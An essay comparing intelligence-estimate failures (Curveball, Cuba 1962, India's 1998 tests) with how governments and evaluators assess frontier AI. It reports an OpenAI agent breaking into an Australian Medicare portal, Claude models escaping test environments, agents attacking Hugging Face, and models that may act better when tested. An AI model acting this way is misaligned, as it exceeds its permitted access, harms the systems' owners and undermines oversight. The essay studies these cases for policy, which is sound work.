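# Lessons of intelligence failure for assessing advanced AI

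## What intelligence estimates are and how they fail

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement for decision-makers about something that its writers cannot know directly or that has not happened yet. Agencies have produced estimates for about eighty years, on questions such as the size of a rival's missile force or the chance of an invasion, and scholars and official inquiries have analysed the ones that went wrong. Governments, companies and expert bodies now make comparable judgements about what frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can do, how dangerous they are and how fast they will change. Whether past intelligence failures hold lessons for assessing AI depends on what caused them.

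Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, used the example of a possible Soviet attack on Yugoslavia to explain why estimates are needed. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, he pointed out that the uncertainty could have two sources. Soviet leaders might have already made a decision that American analysts didn't know about, or they might not have decided yet, in which case no spy could have found out the answer. Either way, the analysts had to judge how likely the attack was and find words that conveyed exactly that judgement to the reader.

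### How agencies write a National Intelligence Estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the formal estimate that the US intelligence agencies agree on, with dissents recorded. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced it soon after he became Director of Central Intelligence in October 1950. *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) attributes the Director's authority over it partly to Pearl Harbor. Members of Congress had learned from the investigation of the attack that several parts of the government held information pointing to it but nobody had combined it, so they wanted one person to be responsible for doing so. Each NIE was therefore the Director's own. The heads of the other agencies could argue with him and record any remaining disagreement in a footnote, but they could not outvote him.

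Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz described the later procedure in the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* (2009). A senior policymaker or congressional leader usually requests an estimate. A National Intelligence Officer writes terms of reference, which set the questions, the timetable and who drafts each part. Analysts from several agencies write a first draft, and the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, critiques it. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line and assign a level of confidence to each key judgement. They also discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the intelligence. Finally, the heads of all the agencies, sixteen at the time, review and approve the document.

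All this normally takes several months and can take more than a year, although the agencies finished the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in less than a month. Rosenbach and Peritz also warned that agencies working together may block one another, settle for wording so weak that everyone can accept it, or stop raising opposing views without noticing.

An NIE states both how likely an event is and how confident analysts are in that judgement, and readers easily confuse the two. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines the terms for likelihood: "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, such as the amount of evidence, the quality of the sources and the analysts' grasp of the subject. An analyst might think an attack likely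 but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it does not define high, moderate and low confidence, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for them.

### Estimating, warning and acting

In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) reviewed the case studies and found no agreed definition of an intelligence failure. Politicians and journalists apply the phrase to almost any unwelcome surprise. The narrower term "estimative failure" means an estimate that was materially wrong, or wrongly confident, on a question that mattered to a decision. The definition includes confidence because decision-makers act on it. For example, the 2002 Iraq estimate stated with "high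 confidence" that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes (Senate review of the estimate, *Explaining Uncertainties*).

Analysts who judge a danger correctly can still fail to warn of it, because they deliver the judgement too late, in words too vague to use, or to someone who cannot act on it. Decision-makers may also fail to act on a warning that arrived in time. Gomez gives the example of a 1990 US estimate that correctly foresaw Yugoslavia's breakup amid ethnic violence but had no apparent effect on US policy. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging the analysis, the communication and the decision-makers' receptiveness separately, each as a matter of degree. This is more useful than a single verdict of success or failure, since better analysis does not help if nobody reads the warning.

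### Misses and false alarms

An intelligence estimate can fail through a miss, which is a failure to see a real threat, or a false alarm, which is a report of a threat that is absent or smaller than stated. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes that critics blamed US agencies for failing to alert policymakers before 11 September 2001 and then for exaggerating Iraq's capabilities before the 2003 war.

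| Case | Judgement and outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, late 1950s | US estimates credited the Soviet Union with far more long-range missiles than it had built | False alarm |
| Cuba, 1962 | US analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba, and it did | Miss |
| October 1973 war | Israeli and US agencies judged that Arab armies would not attack, and they did | Miss |
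| 11 September 2001 | US agencies did not foresee an attack with hijacked airliners | Miss |
| Iraq, 2002 | The NIE held that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, and US forces found no evidence of them | False alarm |

The attacks of 11 September fit the table least well. Schmitt notes that the official commission of inquiry saw the core analytic failure as a lack of imagination. But the commission also criticised aviation security and the way policymakers had set intelligence priorities, so estimating was only part of the failure.

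Measures that reduce missed threats tend to increase false alarms, and vice versa. In an invented example, analysts examine 100 suspicious developments, of which 10 are real threats. Under a strict standard of proof, they report 6 of the real threats and 9 of the 90 harmless developments. When they relax the standard, they report 9 of the real threats but also 27 harmless developments. The share of reports that are real threats falls from 40 per cent (6 out of 15) to 25 per cent (9 out of 36). Changing the standard can only trade one error for the other, so reducing both requires better evidence or a better way of reading it.

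False alarms also affect how people receive the next warning. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) reports that Israeli commanders considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

Counting errors does not settle whether analysts should lean toward warning or reassurance. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who dismissed every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Those two errors would have been the world wars. A successful warning may also be counted as a false alarm if the attacker learns that surprise is lost and calls off the attack.

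### Why some failure may be unavoidable

Betts argued that no reorganisation of intelligence could prevent such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a disaster fade. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. If a leader gives rival views an equal hearing, for instance, mistaken arguments gain strength along with sound ones, and a non-expert has to choose between experts who disagree. Betts compared six proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence after the October war with American practice and found a counterpart for each, yet American agencies had also missed the war. Remedies can also cancel each other out. After 2001 the chief recommendation was to share more information, whereas a decade earlier, when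 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Soviet spy, overseers had wanted tighter limits on who saw reports about secret operations. FAS's *In Print* (2007) takes that example from a later book by Betts, in which he still favoured reform if it was incremental. He attributed the major failures chiefly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

Robert Jervis put more weight on the analysts' reasoning and defended a good part of it. He studied both the Iraq estimate and the CIA's slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, distinguished two kinds of failure. An estimate may not match what people later learn, or the analysis may fall short of what good intelligence work could have achieved. He thought critics keep inferring bad analysis from a wrong answer, although the conclusion that the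 evidence best supports may be false. He did find serious errors in both cases. Analysts left crucial assumptions unexamined, held beliefs that no evidence could have refuted, and did not ask what they ought to be seeing if they were right. But he thought better work would mainly have made the estimates less certain, not led to fundamentally different conclusions. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, accordingly identifies the real failure over Iraq as the certainty with which the agencies presented their view.

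Thomas Powers rejected this account in an exchange with Jervis in The New York Review of Books in 2010. He argued that political pressure was the obvious explanation because the evidence on Iraq was so thin and the error suited the White House so well. Jervis replied that the White House also wanted the CIA to affirm links between Saddam Hussein and terrorism, and the agency refused. He added that the intelligence services of countries opposed to the war had reached similar conclusions about Iraq's weapons. Powers denied this, citing German warnings about an important source. Jervis's argument about terrorism is the better one, and Powers granted that the CIA had not given way on every point. But pressure could still have worked where the evidence was ambiguous enough to allow it.

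The disagreement matters outside the Iraq case because it changes what to look for. If pressure produced the error, the concern is an assessor whose superiors want a particular answer. But if the error came from reasonable inference, even an entirely independent assessor could make it by starting from a plausible belief that nobody has tried to refute.

### The AI assessments in question

Judgements about frontier AI come in several kinds of document, with different authors and different access to the evidence:

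- System cards, which developers publish with their new models. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The card reports on pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's capabilities or behaviour before release, and usually gives the company's own view of the risks.
- Government tests. The main testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
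- Annual threat assessments, in which intelligence agencies survey the dangers facing a country, including what rival states may do with AI.
- Expert surveys, which ask researchers or forecasters how probable some development is, or when they expect it.
- International scientific reports, such as the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries summarise the research.

These documents contain both measurements and estimates. The share of test problems that a model solved is a measurement. The claim that the model could not give real help to someone building a weapon is an estimate, because it goes beyond any score. A claim about what models will be able to do in two years is also an estimate. Both of Kent's sources of uncertainty apply here. The present capability exists but testers know it imperfectly, while the future one depends partly on decisions that nobody has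 made yet. System cards can also err in the same two directions as intelligence estimates. Declaring a dangerous model safe is a miss, and crediting a model with a dangerous capability it lacks is a false alarm.

### When a lesson transfers

People who assess AI have borrowed many terms from intelligence and defence, including "threat assessment", "red team" and "indicators". Shared vocabulary alone does not show that a lesson transfers, so one has to identify the conditions that produced a past error and check whether they hold for AI.

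Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, take four conditions to check for from earlier reviews of strategic surprise: an adversary concealed its intentions, observers assumed the event could not happen, decision-makers were occupied with other matters, or barriers between organisations kept information apart. Concealment may well be present when a state develops AI in secret, and then agencies' methods against deception are relevant. It is absent when a technology spreads into harmful uses that nobody planned. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that technological disruption can occur without human intention, and looking for a deceiver would then be wasted effort.

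Analysts can make mistaken assumptions even without an adversary, so this kind of failure carries over more easily to assessing advanced AI. One cited example is from 2025, when the Chinese AI system DeepSeek appeared and shocked US policymakers who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

Identifying the condition that caused an intelligence failure is harder than checking whether the assessment of AI shares it. Jervis warned that studying failures alone cannot establish causes, because the same habits of mind may have been present in estimates that turned out well. Comparisons within a single case help, as with the CIA's different answers on weapons and on terrorism. The faults that an official inquiry lists after a disaster are therefore only possible causes, and each needs some evidence that it contributed to the failure before anyone looks for it in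 the assessment of AI.

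## Depending on AI developers for the evidence

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies claimed that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Their main source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", had invented his story, and the CIA did not interview him until a year after the invasion. This was a case of source dependence, which means relying on evidence from one supplier, or from several that share an origin, without an independent way to check it. Governments that assess frontier AI also rely on a few suppliers for their evidence, since developers own the models and hold the records of their training and use.

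### How one informant came to look like several

Germany's intelligence service, the BND, controlled access to Curveball. It questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which summarised a presidential commission's findings, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let the Americans question him, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans and spoke no English. The one American official who met him, for a medical assessment in May 2000, found that his English was excellent and worried that he had turned up with a hangover.

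According to the National Security Archive, the German service also refused to certify his information and withheld the transcripts of his interviews. American analysts therefore could not know what the interviewers had asked or whether his answers had changed over time. They could check only whether his descriptions were technically plausible and fitted other information. His story passed both checks, but a story carefully invented by a chemical engineer might have passed them too. The DIA did not try to establish his reliability, because its officers saw their role as passing on information and thought validation was the analysts' job.

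Even the content of Curveball's claims is disputed. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior BND officials said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. In the American version, he was at a production site when an accident killed 12 workers. Without the transcripts, the CIA could not tell whether such a claim came from him or from someone who relayed his account.

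Satellite images, one independent check, showed a wall across the path that the mobile trailers supposedly took. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. By then, travel records had shown that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

The 2002 estimate cited Curveball and three other sources for its claim about mobile laboratories. Each of the other three had supplied a single report. The DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator but had never withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story in 2003. Readers of the estimate and some senior officials could not see how much of it depended on Curveball. In autumn 2002 a BND representative told the head of a CIA division that Curveball might be a fabricator.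 The division head thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence.

### What a government tester receives

A frontier model is in some ways a better source than a defector, because testers can ask it the same question thousands of times and separate teams can compare their results. But the developer decides whether testers get the model. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to demand access to a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 gave it access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for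 public transparency about the tests.

Testers work on whichever version of a model the developer supplies. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and they may keep changing a model after the tests have begun. Testers can measure what their copy does, but they have to trust the developer to release the same version to the public. Access after release lets them repeat the tests on the public product and catch any differences, but it does not help with models that a company uses only internally.

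The developer can supply a model with or without its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user could obtain and how easily an attacker could get round them. Only tests without them show what the model itself can do, and testers who never receive that version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In November 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases they got round the safeguards they tested, and they called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

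Testers need time because they can prove that a model is capable of something by making it happen once, but cannot prove that the model is incapable of it. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, testers who have time for 1,000 runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Executive Order 14409 asks companies for a voluntary review window of only 30 days. A short test can still find a lot. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

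It is harder for an outsider to learn how a company trained a model or used it internally, since a test of the finished model may not reveal this. The company may have trained the model in a way that rewarded cheating, or its staff may have seen the model break rules in daily work. The American agreements promised access to models, which is different from access to records of training and internal use. METR obtained more when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers were still the company's own statements, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

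Developers can also restrict what testers publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by its reporters, that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies said that trade secrets and evidence of risk can overlap, which leads to disputes. METR had more freedom in early 2026, when it examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence it disclosed, but they had no editorial control (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers must take METR's word for that, but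 METR has less reason than the companies to mislead them.

Governments do not always publish their test results either, and CAISI has halted its public reports. Without published results, other assessors cannot tell whether a developer's claim passed a government test or was never tested by a government.

### Why five reports may be worth little more than one

Suppose a minister receives five reassuring reports about a model: the developer's system card, two government tests, an outside evaluator's review and a summary by a scientific panel. If all five depend on the same copy of the model and the same company records, they may all contain the same mistake. Statisticians describe how closely the reports' errors are related with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the reports err together by the same amount.

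For n equally reliable reports, where every pair has the same correlation, the effective number of independent reports is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of independent reports whose average would be as accurate as the average of n correlated ones. If v is the variance of a single report's error (a measure of the error's typical size), the average of m independent reports has an error variance of v/m. The average of n correlated reports has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

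With r = 0.8, five reports count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent reports. Twenty reports of the same kind count as only 1.23, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/r, or 1.25. But adding one fully independent report of equal quality to the original five would raise the total from 1.2 to 2.2. A government with money for one more assessment should therefore spend it on evidence from a different origin.

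The correlation between the reports' errors, r, depends on the question. If five teams wrote their own tests to measure how many problems a model can solve, r might be only 0.2, making their reports equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. If the question is whether the model broke rules inside the company, and all five teams rely on the company's logs, r might be 0.95, making the reports equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. These values are invented, and in practice assessors can only guess at r. Even so, asking where each report got its evidence would have shown that Curveball's hundred reports should count as one.

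Two institutions that assess a model separately can still make the same error. If the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, it could mislead both, even if they have never spoken to each other.

### The Medicare disclosure delay

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian institute. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it got the server of the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, to carry out its instructions,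 and opened non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach on 19 September.

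Both OpenAI and the government contributed to the delay. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The government then took nine more days to inform its own leaders and its AI safety institute. OpenAI explained its part of the delay by saying that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later gave up that defence, telling a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

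The government would still have depended on OpenAI's account if the email had come sooner. The company wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister said in very similar words that there was no evidence of access to any of these. That day, Services Australia was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. A reader of both documents might have counted two findings, although the second may largely have repeated the first. It remains unclear whether the model accessed credentials, because ABC Color lists them among the things the model consulted.

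Ordinary pre-deployment evaluation also would not have covered the agent. OpenAI had not released the model, which ran without a public model's usual safeguards. A government tester could have examined every product OpenAI sold without testing the model.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor", and the portal held no personal records. But the length of the delay had little to do with how serious the breach was, because OpenAI could not have reported even a dangerous breach before finding it.

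### Disclosures that harmed the developers

AI companies can reply that the public knows about most of these incidents because the developers disclosed them. OpenAI searched its own records, found the Medicare breach and reported it to a government that had apparently not noticed it. In September it disclosed six other incidents. It also announced that it was holding back a version of its Astra model after it failed safety evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. Both companies brought in METR to investigate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

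This is a strong reply. Curveball probably told his story to win asylum, so he gained from being believed. OpenAI's report instead brought it a public rebuke from a prime minister and a summons to a parliamentary inquiry. Self-interest is a poor explanation for a report that damages the company making it, so assessors have good reason to believe such a report.

But the same reasoning gives less support to a company's reassurances. A company that says its model entered someone's server is making an admission, but its claim that the model took no credentials protects the company and needs an independent check. Admissions also can't show how many incidents a company has missed or kept to itself. OpenAI found the Australian breach by reviewing its records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made headlines. Without that attack, it might have found the breach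 much later or never.

Claims about dangerous capabilities are harder to classify. A company that says its model is too powerful to release invites regulation, but it also advertises the model to customers and investors. Such a claim may be a false alarm, as Curveball's was.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators could study training records and talk to staff, which would answer many questions that pre-deployment tests leave open.

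Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

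The agreements that followed differ widely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives Anthropic's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives the terms OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
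| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company without detection | Four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Covers one run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
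| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the pledge describes. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

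Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, the company limits whom they may talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The criticism is fair, because evaluators whose scope is fixed in advance cannot follow a lead into another part of the company. METR had asked for a wider study that included internal incidents.

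The rule on staff interviews resembles the BND's control over the Curveball transcripts. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that a gap exists, which readers of the 2002 estimate did not.

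The companies also choose their evaluators and in some cases pay them. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A developer that dislikes a report could withhold access next time, so refusing money does not make an evaluator fully independent.

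The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September extends the idea to external auditors. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), which leaves the choice of auditor to the company. The government has since taken a stricter tone on incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the leaders of a new federal task force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force plans a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

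### Laws that compel disclosure

Laws could take away developers' choice about whether and when to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. OpenAI took 29 days to disclose the Medicare breach after documenting it, so either deadline would have led to disclosure at least two weeks earlier.

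Neither law is likely to have covered the case. California's definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach injured nobody. A report to California would also have gone to state officials, not to the people responsible for an Australian server. A useful reporting duty would have to cover minor break-ins by AI agents and require the developer to tell the victim. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

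Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, to evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and to fine developers for refusing access or giving misleading answers. The American analysts in the Curveball case had no such powers over the BND. But the Act mainly concerns models already on the European market, and it is less certain how far it applies to models still in internal testing. Officials also need to know what to ask for. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known to request the records of the June test before learning that something had gone wrong in it.

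Audits can help because an auditor may look through records without waiting for a report. Illinois will require audits from 2028. How much auditors find will depend on who chooses them and how much of the record they can search. A small sample from billions of runs could easily miss a single break-in.

Employees of AI developers may know where to look for evidence. CIA officers doubted Curveball before the war and told their superiors, but their doubts never reached the Secretary of State, who used Curveball's story in a speech to the United Nations. A protected channel to someone outside the chain of command might have carried those doubts further. California's law protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic dangers, but legal protection may not be enough. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company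 information". Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### Evidence that governments can gather themselves

Governments can collect some evidence without the developer's help. They can buy access to a released model and test it for as long as they want, but only with its safeguards in place. If a company publishes the model for anyone to download, governments can run it on their own computers and try to remove the safeguards. Investigators with legal powers can go further, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

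The victims of an incident also have evidence. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account with its own server logs, much as the CIA could have used the satellite images of the wall to challenge Curveball's account. The server logs may well have contained traces of the agent's visit from the first morning, but Services Australia began investigating only after it read OpenAI's email twelve weeks later.

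## Judging AI systems and rivals as if they thought like the assessor

Server logs can show what an AI agent did, but an assessor also has to judge why and what it may do next. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with foreign leaders, and often approach it by imagining what they would do in the leader's position. This can lead to mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that the subject has the same values as the assessor, and reasons and acts as the assessor would in its place.

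### The estimate on Cuba

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were delivering more and more military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate concluding that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

The conclusions printed in CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), together with Sherman Kent's later account, show how the analysts reasoned:

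1. The Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was sending weapons to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack.
2. An offensive base in Cuba might provoke the very attack that Moscow wanted to deter.
3. Soviet leaders understood this, because they knew how strongly Americans felt about a communist Cuba.
4. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises of the Cold War and would be cautious again.

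The analysts acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and considered both incompatible with Soviet policy. *Telegram 77871*, a cable that summarised the estimate for the CIA's director, John McCone, on 18 September, added that missiles were unlikely unless Soviet policy changed radically, and that nothing yet indicated such a change. The cable also said senior officials knew that Cuba's new air-defence missiles might soon hide further developments from American reconnaissance. If that happened, an absence of evidence would be less reassuring.

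The first premise was largely correct. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a reassessment published in the CIA's journal, confirms that Soviet leaders feared an American invasion of Cuba. But the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. His wish to protect Cuba, which the analysts had counted as a reason against missiles, was therefore a reason to send them. Kent admitted that his analysts had not followed their own argument about deterrence that far.

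The third premise involved mirror-imaging. The analysts knew how the United States would react and assumed that Moscow knew it too. Smith found no sign that anyone had tested this assumption. In his view, the analysts had imagined a Soviet leader who was essentially "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Mirror-imaging explains only part of the error, however, because the fourth premise rested on what Soviet leaders had done before, not on what Americans would have done.

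### Kent's defence

Kent, whose board had produced the estimate, defended it in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He began with the evidence. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand items of information in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have referred to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of these should have made anyone stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved the observers wrong, so analysts had good reason to doubt their reports.

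Critics told Kent that his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He found this unhelpful because analysts already treated it as the first rule of their work. He doubted that special exercises would improve on what they already did. One intelligence service had assembled a team, including some former communists, to play the Kremlin. The team soon produced impeccably Marxist solutions that no Soviet leader would have considered.

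Kent then set out when a foreign leader's behaviour is predictable. The leader must be sane, well informed, obliged to discuss decisions with others, and aware of the country's traditions and interests. Analysts usually judge such a leader correctly, but they will probably be wrong if any of these conditions fails and they have no direct evidence of what the leader intends. Kent explained the failure by saying that his analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even thought the outcome partly vindicated them, because the United States reacted as strongly as they had expected and Khrushchev had to back down.

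Kent is persuasive about the evidence, but his account of Khrushchev concedes much of the criticism. Whether a decision looks like a mistake depends on the decision-maker's beliefs, but the analysts had worked out the risk from their own knowledge of American opinion. Kent speculated afterwards that Moscow had seen American setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as signs of weakening resolve. Smith, relying on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, replies that Khrushchev thought the United States aggressive, not weak. Khrushchev's reasoning was still in dispute decades later, so the analysts of 1962 could hardly have been sure of it.

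The analysts could have stated the third premise and told readers that the conclusion depended on it, as Smith recommends. This might not have changed the conclusion, but it would have shown readers which belief to check. McCone disagreed with the analysts and had said in August that the Soviets would take the risk. He turned out to be right, but that doesn't show that he reasoned better, and some who heard his arguments remembered them as unconvincing.

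### India's nuclear tests

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and US agencies had again failed to foresee it. The CIA's director, George Tenet, conceded in his *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998) that "We did not get it right." Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for him, found that intelligence officers and policymakers had both expected India's new governing party, the BJP, to behave like a Western one. Western politicians often drop campaign promises once in office, and an American government would have wanted to keep the economic advantages that India would lose by testing, but the BJP meant what it had promised. Jeremiah also attributed the surprise to Indian secrecy. India had hidden its preparations well, partly because American protests over earlier preparations in 1995 and 1996 had revealed what the United States could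 see. Asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian secrecy, he answered "About equal." He recommended bringing in outside experts whenever a country goes through a major change, such as the election of a new kind of government.

### Treating a model as a person or as a tool

Unlike Khrushchev and the BJP's leaders, an AI model isn't human. An assessor may still treat it as a person whose character shows in its conversation, and so expect a model that gives polite and thoughtful answers to behave considerately elsewhere. Or the assessor may treat it as an obedient tool that carries out an instruction and stops when it can't. This second view can also be a form of mirror-imaging, though it sounds more sober, because it assumes that the model will interpret an instruction as its author meant it.

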